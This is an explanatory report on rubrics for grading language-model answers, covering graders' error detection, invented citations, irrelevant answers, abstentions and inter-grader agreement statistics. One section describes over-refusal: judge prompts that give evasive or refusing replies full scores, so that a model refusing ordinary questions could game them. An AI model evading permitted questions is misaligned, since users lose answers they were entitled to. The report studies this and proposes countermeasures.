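True statements can mislead when they appear together. Suppose someone asks whether a herbal tea cures colds, and the model replies, "Many people drink this tea when they have a cold. Most of them are well again within ten days." Both sentences may be true, but most people recover from a cold in that time without the tea. Checking each sentence separately would find no fault. The grader can catch this by writing down what an ordinary reader would conclude from the whole answer and checking that conclusion too.

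Finally, claim-level checking doesn't detect missing information, as the unchanged score in Wanner and colleagues' experiment shows. A program can't easily work out from models' answers how many facts a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) points out that the number depends on the question, how much detail the user asked for and what the user needs to know.

### Right conclusion, wrong reasoning

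An answer that reaches the right conclusion for a bad reason is flawed if the user asked only for the conclusion. If the user asked for a proof or an explanation, the answer is incorrect, because the reasoning is the main claim. For example, "The Moon always shows the same face because it does not rotate" is incorrect when the user asked why the Moon always shows the same face. It repeats a true observation from the question, but the explanation is false.

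Errors of this kind are hard to find. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes five datasets of long solutions whose reasoning experts had checked. For medicine, two clinicians read a model's answer to each exam question without seeing the official answer, and described what was wrong with the reasoning. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For a dataset on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, reviewers checked each sentence of the solutions. A sentence counted as flawed if at least two reviewers objected to it and as ambiguous if only one did. In surgery, 479 of 2,383 sentences were ambiguous. For science, experts revised most of a set of deliberately wrong solutions so that the errors would fool non-specialists, and the dataset records the step where the first error in each solution occurs.

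Recchia and colleagues call any solution with a serious error "flawed". Most of their flawed solutions reach a wrong conclusion and would be graded incorrect on the four-grade scale. Their results therefore show how well models detect errors in general, but only partly show how well models could separate flawed answers from incorrect ones.

Five language models judged whether each solution was correct or flawed and tried to name any error. Another language model decided whether the named error matched the one the experts had found. The table gives the results for two of the five models on three datasets.

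| Model and dataset | Flawed solutions recognised as flawed | Flawed solutions with the right error named | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, medicine | 78.1% | 66.2% | 100% |
| o3-mini, science | 95.8% | 61.8% | 55.5% |
| o3-mini, theorems | 98.9% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 47.8% | 30.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o, science | 74.9% | 41.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, theorems | 82.2% | 52.2% | 71.1% |

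In every row, the model identified the right error less often than it detected that something was wrong. On the science questions, o3-mini rejected nearly all the flawed solutions but also almost half of the correct ones, so part of its success came from a general tendency to reject solutions. These results support the rubric's requirement that graders quote or describe the fault. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

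The hardest test used arguments about whether a computer program worked. When the argument reached the wrong verdict, o3-mini identified its faults in 59.9% of cases and a human expert did so in 59.6%. When the verdict was right but the reasoning was bad, the figures fell to 23.6% for o3-mini, the best of the five models, and 26.4% for the expert. Recchia and colleagues found that people and models often missed subtle errors in these arguments. The experts also often disagreed about what the errors were, so some of these cases may have had no single right description. Either way, an evaluator should expect graders to rate some flawed answers as high.

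### Right answer, invented citation

Models sometimes give a correct answer but cite a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support it. This is common in law. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and court precedent mentioned in 189 model answers. The models had invented or misreported 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the laws.

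*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers. The annotators label an answer as hallucinated if it contains any false or unsupported claim, even when the main answer is right, but they mark only the faulty words. One question asks which chapter of the Qur'an has two places of prostration. The model named the right chapter and placed them at verses 18 and 29, but the second should be verse 77. The annotators marked only the number 29.

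This answer would be graded flawed, because the user asked for the chapter and got it. An otherwise correct answer with an invented citation is also flawed. But if the user asked which case established a rule or where a quotation comes from, the source is the main claim, and a wrong source makes the answer incorrect.

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the legal research study *Hallucination-Free?*, warns that citing a real case that doesn't support the claim may do more damage than citing an invented one. That seems right, since a lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to find the problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that even a source that supports the claim may come from the wrong court or be out of date. So the grader has to open the source and check that it applies.

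An answer with no source is a milder case. On a question about the laws of all 50 US states, Vals AI (2025) found that both ChatGPT and the human lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited few authoritative sources. A lawyer would probably grade such an answer as flawed, but a curious layperson might grade it as high, so the rubric should specify the intended reader.

### Contradictions and many small errors

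One question in the experiment by Wanner and colleagues was which tribe Geronimo led. The correct answer is Apache, but one of the falsified answers describes him as a leader of the Sioux tribe, "specifically belonging to the Bedonkohe band of the Chiricahua Apache". Under the rubric, two conflicting main claims make an answer incorrect, because a reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell which one to believe. If the contradiction concerns a side issue, the answer is only flawed.

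When an answer openly corrects itself, a human grader can grade the final version, provided that the answer makes clear which one it is. Two of Claude Sonnet 5.5's replies on AusClinBench gave one answer and then a corrected version, and Epstein's scoring program left them out because it couldn't read them.

Small errors make an answer flawed rather than incorrect, however many there are, as long as its main claim is right. Such errors are common, and of the 1,789 hallucinated answers that Bekhouche and colleagues marked, 396 contained more than one error. One reason not to count errors is that graders notice different numbers of them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience read the same 70 chatbot answers about medicines and found factual errors in 32.9%, 45.7% and 55.7% of them. A grade based on the number of errors would vary in the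 same way.

The exception is a question whose answer has no single main claim, such as a request for a short biography. Wanner and colleagues found that a model labelled about 11 of 29 statements as vital in answers to such open-ended questions. The share rule is useful for these questions if the evaluator lists the essential points before grading starts and applies the rule only to them. A reasonable cut-off is to call the answer incorrect if more than half of those points are wrong or missing.

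### Omissions that change what the reader should do

Suppose a user asks when a stuffed chicken is safe to eat, and the model replies that it is safe once the thigh reaches 74 °C. The stuffing has to reach that temperature too, and it may still be cooler when the thigh is ready. The thigh temperature may be right, but the missing condition makes the main claim false, so the answer is incorrect. If the answer had left out only that the bird carves better after a rest, the omission would not affect safety and would be too minor even for a grade of flawed.

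In medicine, omissions seem to be the larger danger. They accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. That share may be somewhat too high, because their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, scored six models separately for harm from omissions and from bad advice, and all six scored worse on omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad advice. Eighteen of its 125 outputs were empty and got an omission score of 4, but without them its omission average would still be about 0.65.

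Graders can find these omissions only if they know what to look for, so whoever writes the reference answer should list the points that would change the reader's decision. The list should be short, because almost any answer could include one more warning.

### A written rule for the boundary

The following rule adds these decisions to the rubric:

1. Before grading, write down the main claim of a right answer and any point that would change what the reader should do. If the question asks for reasons or a source, include them in the main claim.
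2. Give **incorrect** if the answer's main claim is wrong, if it makes two conflicting main claims without withdrawing one, or if it leaves out a listed point and so leads the reader to the wrong action.
3. If the question has no single main claim, list the essential points instead. Give **incorrect** if the answer gets more than half of them wrong or leaves them out.
4. Otherwise, give **flawed** for any fault that matters, however many there are and however much of the answer is true.
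5. Add the mark "harmful" to any answer that could injure someone or cost them money if they followed it. The mark doesn't change the grade.
6. If no source settles the main claim, add the mark "unsettled" and leave the answer out of the totals. If the experts agree that the question is open, the right main claim is that it is open.

The main drawback of this rule is that a dangerous answer can still be graded flawed, the second-best grade, like the answer that gives 74 °C but tells the cook to rinse the raw chicken. Evaluators therefore have to report the number of harmful answers alongside the grades, and in medicine they may prefer to grade every answer with a severe risk as incorrect. The rule also gives the same grade to an answer that gets one important date wrong and an answer that gets ten wrong, so a model can improve a great deal without its grades changing. Someone who knows the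 subject also has to prepare the main claim and the list of decisive points for every question before grading begins.

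## Telling an irrelevant answer from a useful one

If a user asks about the Moon's rotation, a correct account of its phases is easy to recognise as irrelevant because the subject is different. An irrelevant answer is harder to catch when it stays on the subject, uses the words of the question and contains no mistakes, but the user learns nothing from it. In either case, a grader can ask what a reader can now do or conclude that they couldn't before.

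### Five true answers that don't help

The answers in the table respond to the earlier question *At what temperature is a roast chicken safe to eat?* Each fails the user for a different reason, which a more specific test helps the grader identify.

| What goes wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It answers a different question | "Roast the chicken in an oven at 180 °C." | Write down the question that the answer fits best and compare it with the one the user asked. |
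| It fits any question | "That depends on several factors, so it is best to follow official guidance." | Paste it under an unrelated question. If it fits just as well there, it is too general. |
| It restates the question | "A roast chicken is safe once it is hot enough to be safe." | Cross out everything the user already knew and see what is left. |
| It meets only the letter of the question | "Any temperature. You can eat roast chicken cold from the fridge." | Ask whether the user would have to put the question again in other words. |
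| It buries the answer | Nine paragraphs about roasting, with "74 °C" in the seventh | Read it once at normal speed, put it away and write down the conclusion. |

The answer about the oven is probably the easiest to mistake for a useful one, because the user asked for a temperature and got one. But the oven setting doesn't tell a cook when the meat is done.

A vague answer can still address the question. "Much hotter than a hot bath" is imprecise, but it rules out serving the chicken lukewarm, so it is flawed rather than irrelevant. The answer about "several factors" is irrelevant because it rules out nothing.

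An answer that buries the right temperature still contains it, so it isn't irrelevant either. Under the rubric, graders ignore length, which is fine as long as readers can still find the main claim. If a grader reads the answer once and misses the temperature, many users will too, and the answer is flawed.

The answer "any temperature" is hard to grade. It is true, because people do eat cold roast chicken safely, and it fits the question as worded. Under the rubric, graders check whether an answer would tell the user any of what they asked, so a literal-minded grader could accept this one and even grade it high. The rubric should instead say "any of what they wanted to know". This change will affect few grades on everyday questions, because models seldom take them so literally, but it can affect the grades of most correct answers in mathematics.

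### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then listed as open on ErdosProblems.com, where Thomas Bloom collects problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

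Aletheia checks its own solutions, and it returned 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the problem itself was open-ended.

| Result | Solutions | Share | Closest of the four grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% | Incorrect |
| Technically correct, but missed the intended question | 50 | 25% | Irrelevant |
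| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% | High, or flawed if it contained errors |

If its answers had been graded only as right or wrong, Aletheia would have had 63 successes, but just 13 of them addressed what Erdős wanted to know. The other 50 were valid solutions to different, often trivial problems.

Most of these misses came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can mean two operations in number theory. Bloom's site explains which meanings it uses, but Feng and colleagues hadn't given Aletheia those explanations. The 50 solutions didn't help with the intended problems, so irrelevant is the right grade. They are weaker evidence about the model's ability, because Aletheia often chose a valid reading and had no way to know that the site meant another one. An evaluator who wants to measure ability should put the intended meanings in the prompt.

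Relevance is normally quicker to check than truth, but Feng and colleagues spent the most effort on finding out whether the solutions addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published a solution. Before that step, they counted substantially more than 13 solutions as meaningfully correct. Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof, can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one Erdős meant.

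### When the fault lies in the question

Some problems were too easy because the website had miscopied them or left out a condition. For problem 75, the site had accurately copied the wording from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated the problem there. Aletheia solved the problem as written, which wasn't trivial, and the team learned only from outside experts that Erdős had intended a different one.

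Erdős problem 728 is simple enough to show in full. It concerns factorials, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The problem asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that

*a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!

Both *a* and *b* must be larger than some small fixed fraction of *n*, and the gap *a* + *b* − *n* must be larger than a fixed multiple of log *n*. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a Lean version of the problem, notes that the form shown on the website was trivial because it allowed the gap to be much larger than log *n*.

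To see why that matters, let *a* and *b* both equal *n*. The gap is then *n* + *n* − *n* = *n*, which is far larger than log *n* when *n* is large. The left and right sides both equal *n*! *n*!, so one divides the other. This answer meets every condition, but we learn nothing about factorials from it. Google DeepMind's version rules it out by also requiring the gap to be smaller than another multiple of log *n*.

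*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was settled. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof written by GPT-5.2 Pro and translated into Lean by Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic. The proof was valid for one reading of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that reading. Contributors to the website's forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could also handle the version they had identified as the real problem. It could, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof. That proof finds infinitely many solutions in which the gap lies between any two chosen multiples of log *n* and *a* and *b* are both well below *n*, which rules out the trivial solution.

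Barreto's second request is a good example for evaluators to follow. An answer that uses a loophole without mentioning it is irrelevant to what the user wanted, but it also shows that the question needs rewriting. The grader should add a label such as "faulty question", and the evaluator should correct the wording and put the new question to every model in the comparison. Until then, the evaluator should leave the question out of the totals, because a model could lose marks for reading it accurately. An answer that gives the trivial solution and points out that the question was probably meant to exclude it is useful to the user. If it also solves the intended version, it should be graded high.

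It is better to find such questions before grading starts. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean and sorts unfaithful ones by whether an accurate problem was translated badly, the problem left a detail unstated, or the source was wrong. Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements so far, most of them mistranslations. An audit of one set of 100 found at least 14 more. Seven were still valid problems and no easier than the originals, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could give a model undeserved credit, so the effect on that set's scores is small.

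The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, partly because a proof that comes too easily often exposes a bad statement. Questions that nearly every model gets wrong can also reveal errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of how language models answer statistics exams, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one of 15 models got right, and found two where the official answer was wrong.

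### Replies that decline to answer

The rubric grades a reply that only declines to answer as irrelevant and marks it as an abstention. A study by McGee and colleagues shows what information would be lost without that mark. They gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect, "no conclusion" and "no response". The first four number columns below come from their study. The last column is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect answers.

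| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No conclusion | No response | Correct among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.1% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76.7% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 24.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 71.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 20.5% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.9% | 26.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 72.9% |
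| Claude 4.6 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude 4 | 67.1% | 21.9% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 9.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 67.1% | 26.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 67.1% | 26.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.8% | 24.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 64.4% | 19.2% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Grok 2-vision | 63.0% | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
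| Gemini 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 20.5% | 72.7% |

Four models tie at 67.1% correct, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 9.6% of the questions, compared with 21.9% to 26.0% for the other three. GPT-5 also has the highest share of correct answers among its definite ones. Someone who has to act on the answers would want to know about this difference, though GPT-5 isn't necessarily the best model, since it may have skipped the hardest questions.

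McGee and colleagues counted both kinds of non-answer as incorrect in their accuracy scores. An evaluator could instead grade them as irrelevant or give them their own category. The next table shows how each choice changes two models' totals, out of 73 questions.

| Non-answers count as | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 49 correct, 24 incorrect | 40 correct, 33 incorrect |
| Irrelevant | 49 correct, 17 irrelevant, 7 incorrect | 40 correct, 18 irrelevant, 15 incorrect |
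| Separate categories | 49 correct, 14 no conclusion, 3 no response, 7 incorrect | 40 correct, 3 no conclusion, 15 no response, 15 incorrect |

Counting non-answers as incorrect more than triples GPT-5's errors. Counting them as irrelevant avoids this but gives the two models similar totals, 17 and 18 irrelevant answers, even though GPT-5 mostly wrote that it could not reach a conclusion and Gemini 2.0 mostly returned nothing. McGee and colleagues attribute blank responses to technical errors or content filters, so Gemini's 15 blanks may reveal little about its grasp of statistics. Evaluators should rerun questions that got blank responses before grading them.

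The argument for giving abstentions a fifth category is that users can recognize an abstention but may mistake a fluent digression for an answer. Grading both as irrelevant would also hide how often a cautious model, like Kimi K2.6 in Epstein's clinical test, declines to answer.

There are also good reasons to keep four grades rather than add a fifth for abstentions. Abstentions and digressions both leave the question unanswered, so the user has to look elsewhere. Graders would also need a rule for what counts as an abstention, because models often decline to answer and then add general remarks or half an answer. If abstentions are rare, the fifth category will be nearly empty.

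Marking abstentions within the irrelevant grade gives most of the benefit of both approaches, because the marked answers can be counted with the other irrelevant ones or reported separately without regrading. A published comparison should report them separately whenever the models decline at clearly different rates. How many points an abstention should earn is a separate scoring decision.

Some abstentions are good answers, though. Some questions in one of the statistics exams relied on a result from an earlier question, but the models saw each question alone. The best possible reply identified the missing result, yet it still counted as incorrect. Such a reply should be graded high under the rule for open questions, because the main claim of a right answer here is that the question can't be answered as it stands. McGee and colleagues don't separate these replies from needless abstentions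 in their categories. They describe "no conclusion" in one place as recognising that information is missing and in another as reasoning without reaching a conclusion, and only the first is a good answer.

Requests for clarification need the same distinction. Suppose a user asks how long to roast a chicken and doesn't give its weight. The most useful reply gives a time per kilogram and asks for the weight. The grader can judge that reply like any other answer. A reply that only asks for the weight is reasonable, but it gives the user nothing to act on yet. The evaluator can then supply a weight and grade the model's next reply. If the test allows only one reply, it is fairer to mark the request as a clarification and report it separately from the grades. If the user has already given the weight, asking for it again is irrelevant.

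### How a rubric can miss evasion

A rubric that checks only for mistakes will reward a model for saying nothing. In 2021, TruthfulQA addressed this by scoring truth and informativeness separately. "I have no comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false, so a model that always gave this reply would get a perfect score for truth and zero for informativeness. Later evaluators kept the idea in different forms. CRAG separates missing answers from incorrect ones, and some commercial tools now use a dozen or so separate measures, which makes it easy to overlook how each one treats an evasive reply.

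Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use and test language models, can have an LLM judge score a model's responses. AWS publishes the prompts for one such judge in *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*. Under the prompt for following instructions, the judge must decide whether a response respects every explicit instruction. If the response is purely evasive, without even a partial or related answer, the judge must still answer "Yes", which earns the full score of 1.

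Suppose a model is asked to name three cities in Europe. If it names only two, it gets "No", or 0, because it failed an explicit instruction, but if it replies "I'd rather not discuss cities", it gets "Yes". A developer could therefore raise the score on this measure by making the model refuse whenever it might get part of an instruction wrong.

AWS may have wanted to avoid penalising a refusal twice, since another prompt counts refusals. But "Not applicable", which produces no score, would be a better option for purely evasive replies. The prompt for following instructions already includes it for inputs that contain no explicit instructions.

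Other Bedrock measures have similar gaps. The faithfulness prompt, which checks for claims that conflict with the user's material, treats an evasive response as faithful by default. The professional style prompt gives most simple evasions a good mark. The refusal measure doesn't count a reply that changes the subject without openly refusing. Measures such as relevance, completeness and helpfulness therefore have to catch evasive replies. One of the two completeness prompts handles them well. Its grading depends on whether the information needed for an answer was available, so "there isn't enough information" is acceptable if true and incomplete if false.

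Each of these prompts may be defensible for what it measures, but scores for instruction following or faithfulness can mislead when they are reported alone or averaged with the other scores. A simple precaution is to pair every question with the reply "I can't help with that" and grade it with the rubric. If that reply scores well on a measure, the evaluator should always report the abstention rate alongside that measure.

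### What the user wanted, and who the user is

When a prompt has more than one reading, the grader must decide which one the user meant. The surrounding text often makes this clear, as the definitions on Bloom's site would have for many of Aletheia's problems. If it doesn't, the grader can consider which reading someone would have a reason to ask about. For example, a reading of problem 728 that allows the answer that *n*! *n*! divides itself is unlikely to be the intended one, because that fact is too obvious to need asking about.

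Sometimes a question still has two sensible readings. The other completeness prompt in Bedrock instructs the judge to go by context and intent rather than literal phrasing, and not to penalise reasonable assumptions about an ambiguous question. That is a sensible default, provided the answer makes its assumption clear whenever the other reading would change the result. For example, someone who lives high in the mountains and asks for the boiling point of water can use "100 °C at sea level" but may be misled by "100 °C".

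The evaluator should write the accepted readings into the reference answer before anyone sees the models' answers. Otherwise graders may settle on whichever reading suits the answer in front of them. The forum's contributors decided what problem 728 meant only after Barreto had posted his first proof. This did no harm, because they chose a harder version, which the AI systems then solved. In a comparison of two models, a late decision could favour one of them, so the graders would have to regrade every answer under the new reading.

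Even when the question is clear, an answer can be useful to one person and useless to another. "The Moon is tidally locked" answers the Moon question for an astronomy student but means nothing to most ten-year-olds. A grader can check whether the statement is true without knowing who asked, but has to imagine a reader to judge whether it is useful. Two graders who imagine different readers may therefore give it different grades.

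How useful the results on the Erdős problems are also depends on the reader. Feng and colleagues' 13 meaningfully correct solutions include cases where Aletheia found that someone had already solved the problem. These finds are useful to Bloom, who can take the problems off his list of open ones, but not to a mathematician looking for new results. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts only four open problems that Aletheia solved autonomously. Even the 50 solutions that missed the point were useful to the people who maintain the list, since Feng and colleagues planned to propose better wording for those problems.

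A proof can also be correct but hard to read. Lean had verified the proof of problem 728, but Sothanaphan thought few people would find the Lean version easy to digest. He used ChatGPT to help translate it into ordinary mathematical prose, then checked the result by hand. The Lean file is a high answer for someone who only wants to know whether the statement is true, but closer to a buried one for someone who wants to know why. To settle such cases, the rubric's description of the intended reader should include what they already know and how they plan to use the answer.

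## Grading with people and measuring their agreement

Two people can apply the same rubric to the same answer and still choose different grades. Some of these differences are avoidable, such as when a grader recognises an answer from a favourite model or becomes stricter over the weeks. A fixed procedure prevents many of them, and double grading shows how many remain.

### The procedure in order

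1. Choose at least two graders who know the subject well enough to notice a false statement that sounds right.
2. Hide which model wrote each answer behind a neutral name such as "Answer A".
3. Shuffle the answers, using a different order for each grader.
4. As a pilot, have all the graders grade the same 20 to 50 answers independently.
5. Discuss the disagreements, rewrite the lines of the rubric that caused them, and test the new version on fresh answers.
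6. Grade the full set, and have a second grader grade a random sample of it without seeing the first grades. Don't tell the graders which answers are in the sample.
7. Adjudicate the disagreements, which means settling them by a procedure written down beforehand. For example, a third grader could read the answer, the rubric and both graders' reasons, and then decide.
8. Mix some answers from early in the project into later batches, to check whether the graders' standards have drifted.

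Shin, Li and colleagues describe a good pilot in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*. Before two subject experts judged 249 replies from an AI programming tutor, they studied the definitions and some worked examples, judged the same 20 random replies, and met to resolve ambiguities and refine the guidelines. They checked in again halfway through the full set. Disputed training cases were added to the worked examples so the experts could look up their earlier decisions when judging similar replies.

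The grading website for *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a test of research-level mathematical proofs, is a useful example of how to hide which model wrote each answer. Each grader sees the answers to a question under neutral, shuffled names and learns which model wrote which only after grading them all. Graders also keep notes on their own decisions, which helps them grade the last answer by the same standard as the first. Someone who uses a model every day may still recognise its style, but evaluators can at least delete any mention of the model's name and put all the answers in the same format.

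Double grading a sample adds little time. The physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues took about four minutes to rate a whole answer. At that speed, grading 1,000 answers takes about 67 hours, and double grading 200 of them adds about 13. But adjudicating the sample doesn't correct the grades of the other 800 answers. If two graders disagree on 30% of the sample, they would probably have disagreed on about 30% of the rest. With a rate that high, it is better to revise the rubric and start again, or to double grade everything. The evaluator should also keep the original grades, because agreement after a discussion shows only that the graders could reach a compromise.

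Regrading old answers can reveal both drift and inconsistency. Suppose a grader regrades 40 answers and changes eight of the grades. If four went up and four went down, the grader is inconsistent but has not become stricter. If seven went down and one went up, the grader has probably become stricter, but a split that uneven would still happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the sample can't be tiny. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested its graders' consistency with only five repeated questions, enough to catch a very erratic grader but not gradual drift.

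### How graders can prefer style to substance

The choice of graders can change which answers rank highest. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this using answers with deliberate faults. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some imitated the spelling or grammar mistakes of a person learning English. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed the instructions. One answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day to combat stress, along with "Floga", an invented mixture of flute playing and yoga.

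Graders saw two answers to the same question side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. A group of 377 people made 5,280 comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, made 200 of the same comparisons after two tutorials on the criteria.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every player starts at the same level, here 1000, and gains points by winning. If one kind of answer has a rating *d* points above another, its expected chance of winning is

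1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points, for example, means a 64% chance.

| Kind of answer | Rating from crowd workers | Rating from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct but only about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

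The study's best-known result is that the crowd workers rated answers with several major factual errors above correct answers that were short or ungrammatical. The lead over short answers is 55 points, which means a 58% chance of winning. But the lead over ungrammatical answers is only 10 points, or a 51% chance, which is practically a tie.

The result does not hold for the experts, who ranked answers with major factual errors last in this table. They rated a short correct answer 137 points above a longer one with major errors, which means the short answer would win 69% of the time. The experts' ratings are less precise because they come from far fewer comparisons, but the gap is large. It isn't clear whether their education or the tutorials caused the difference.

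Wu and Aji then asked graders to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. This barely helped the crowd workers, who gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955. The experts gave them 1040 and 787. So a separate question about accuracy won't help much if the graders don't check the facts. The website made the crowd workers wait 20 seconds before answering, and all of them had completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. Such a record is evidently a poor guide to whether someone will check a claim.

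The four grades make a grader's job easier. Graders ignore length and style under the rubric, so they don't have to weigh factual errors against poor writing, and they can use a reference answer to spot a wrong main claim. But a reference answer seldom covers every side remark, so graders who don't check facts will still grade many flawed answers as high.

### Cohen's kappa on 200 answers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which both graders gave the same grade. The table shows invented results for 200 answers. Rows show grader A's grades and columns show grader B's, so the 12 in the first row is the number of answers that A graded high and B graded flawed.

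| Grader A | B: high | B: flawed | B: irrelevant | B: incorrect | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 106 |
| Flawed | 14 | 24 | 4 | 8 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 7 | 3 | 14 | 24 |
| Total for B | 106 | 48 | 19 | 27 | 200 |

The graders agreed on 90 + 24 + 9 + 14 = 137 of the 200 answers, or 68.5%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Each grader gave high to 106 answers, or 53%. If they had assigned grades at random but at their usual rates, both would have chosen high for 0.53 × 0.53, or 28.1%, of the answers. The same calculation gives 6.0% for flawed, 1.0% for irrelevant and 1.6% for incorrect, so chance alone would produce 36.7% agreement.

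Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the graders covered. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.685 − 0.367) / (1 − 0.367) ≈ 0.50.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are often called "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The crowd workers and experts in Wu and Aji's study had a kappa of 0.08.

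With 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval around this kappa runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. With 50 answers, it would run from about 0.30 to 0.70, which is too wide to tell mediocre agreement from good. This is the main reason to double grade a couple of hundred answers if the budget allows.

A single kappa also doesn't show which grades the graders disagree on. Agreement on one grade is twice the number of answers that both graders gave that grade, divided by the total number of times the two graders used it. Each grader marked 106 answers high, and they agreed on 90 of them, so agreement on high is 2 × 90 / (106 + 106), or about 0.85.

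| Grade | Agreement |
|---|---|
| High | 85% |
| Flawed | 49% |
| Irrelevant | 46% |
| Incorrect | 55% |

These two graders can recognise a high answer, but when one chooses any other grade, the other agrees only about half the time. A developer studying the model's incorrect answers would get quite different collections depending on which of them did the grading.

Merging the four grades into two categories raises agreement. When graders only have to separate high answers from the rest, raw agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.68. When high and flawed form one category and irrelevant and incorrect the other, raw agreement is 85% but kappa is only 0.57. Chance agreement is higher in this second split because both graders put over three quarters of the answers in the larger category. Each kappa fairly describes its own split, but neither measures how reliable the four grades are. An evaluator who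 reports only the share of high answers can quote 0.68, but one who reports all four shares has to quote the four-grade kappa of 0.50.

### Giving partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so confusing high with flawed counts as much as confusing high with incorrect, even though the second mistake is worse. Weighted kappa accounts for the distance between grades. With linear weights, a disagreement between neighbouring grades counts as one step, and a disagreement between high and incorrect counts as three.

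In the order high, flawed, irrelevant, incorrect, the graders were one step apart on 42 answers, two steps apart on 20 and three steps apart on one. That makes 42 + 40 + 3 = 85 steps in total. Random grading at the same rates would produce about 214 steps, so

κ (linear) = 1 − 85/214 ≈ 0.60.

Another common version squares the number of steps, which gives large disagreements more weight, and produces a kappa of about 0.70 for the same table. Because the same 200 pairs of grades can have a kappa of 0.50, 0.60 or 0.70, a published kappa means little unless the type of weights is given.

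Weighted kappa also assumes that the grades have an order, and the place of irrelevant in that order is debatable. In this table, swapping irrelevant and incorrect changes the linearly weighted kappa only from 0.60 to 0.59. The effect could be larger for graders who often confused high answers with irrelevant ones, so it is worth calculating kappa for both orders. Weighted kappa also assumes that all the steps between grades are equally large, which is harder to defend. Plain kappa is the safer main figure for the four grades, with weighted kappa reported beside it.

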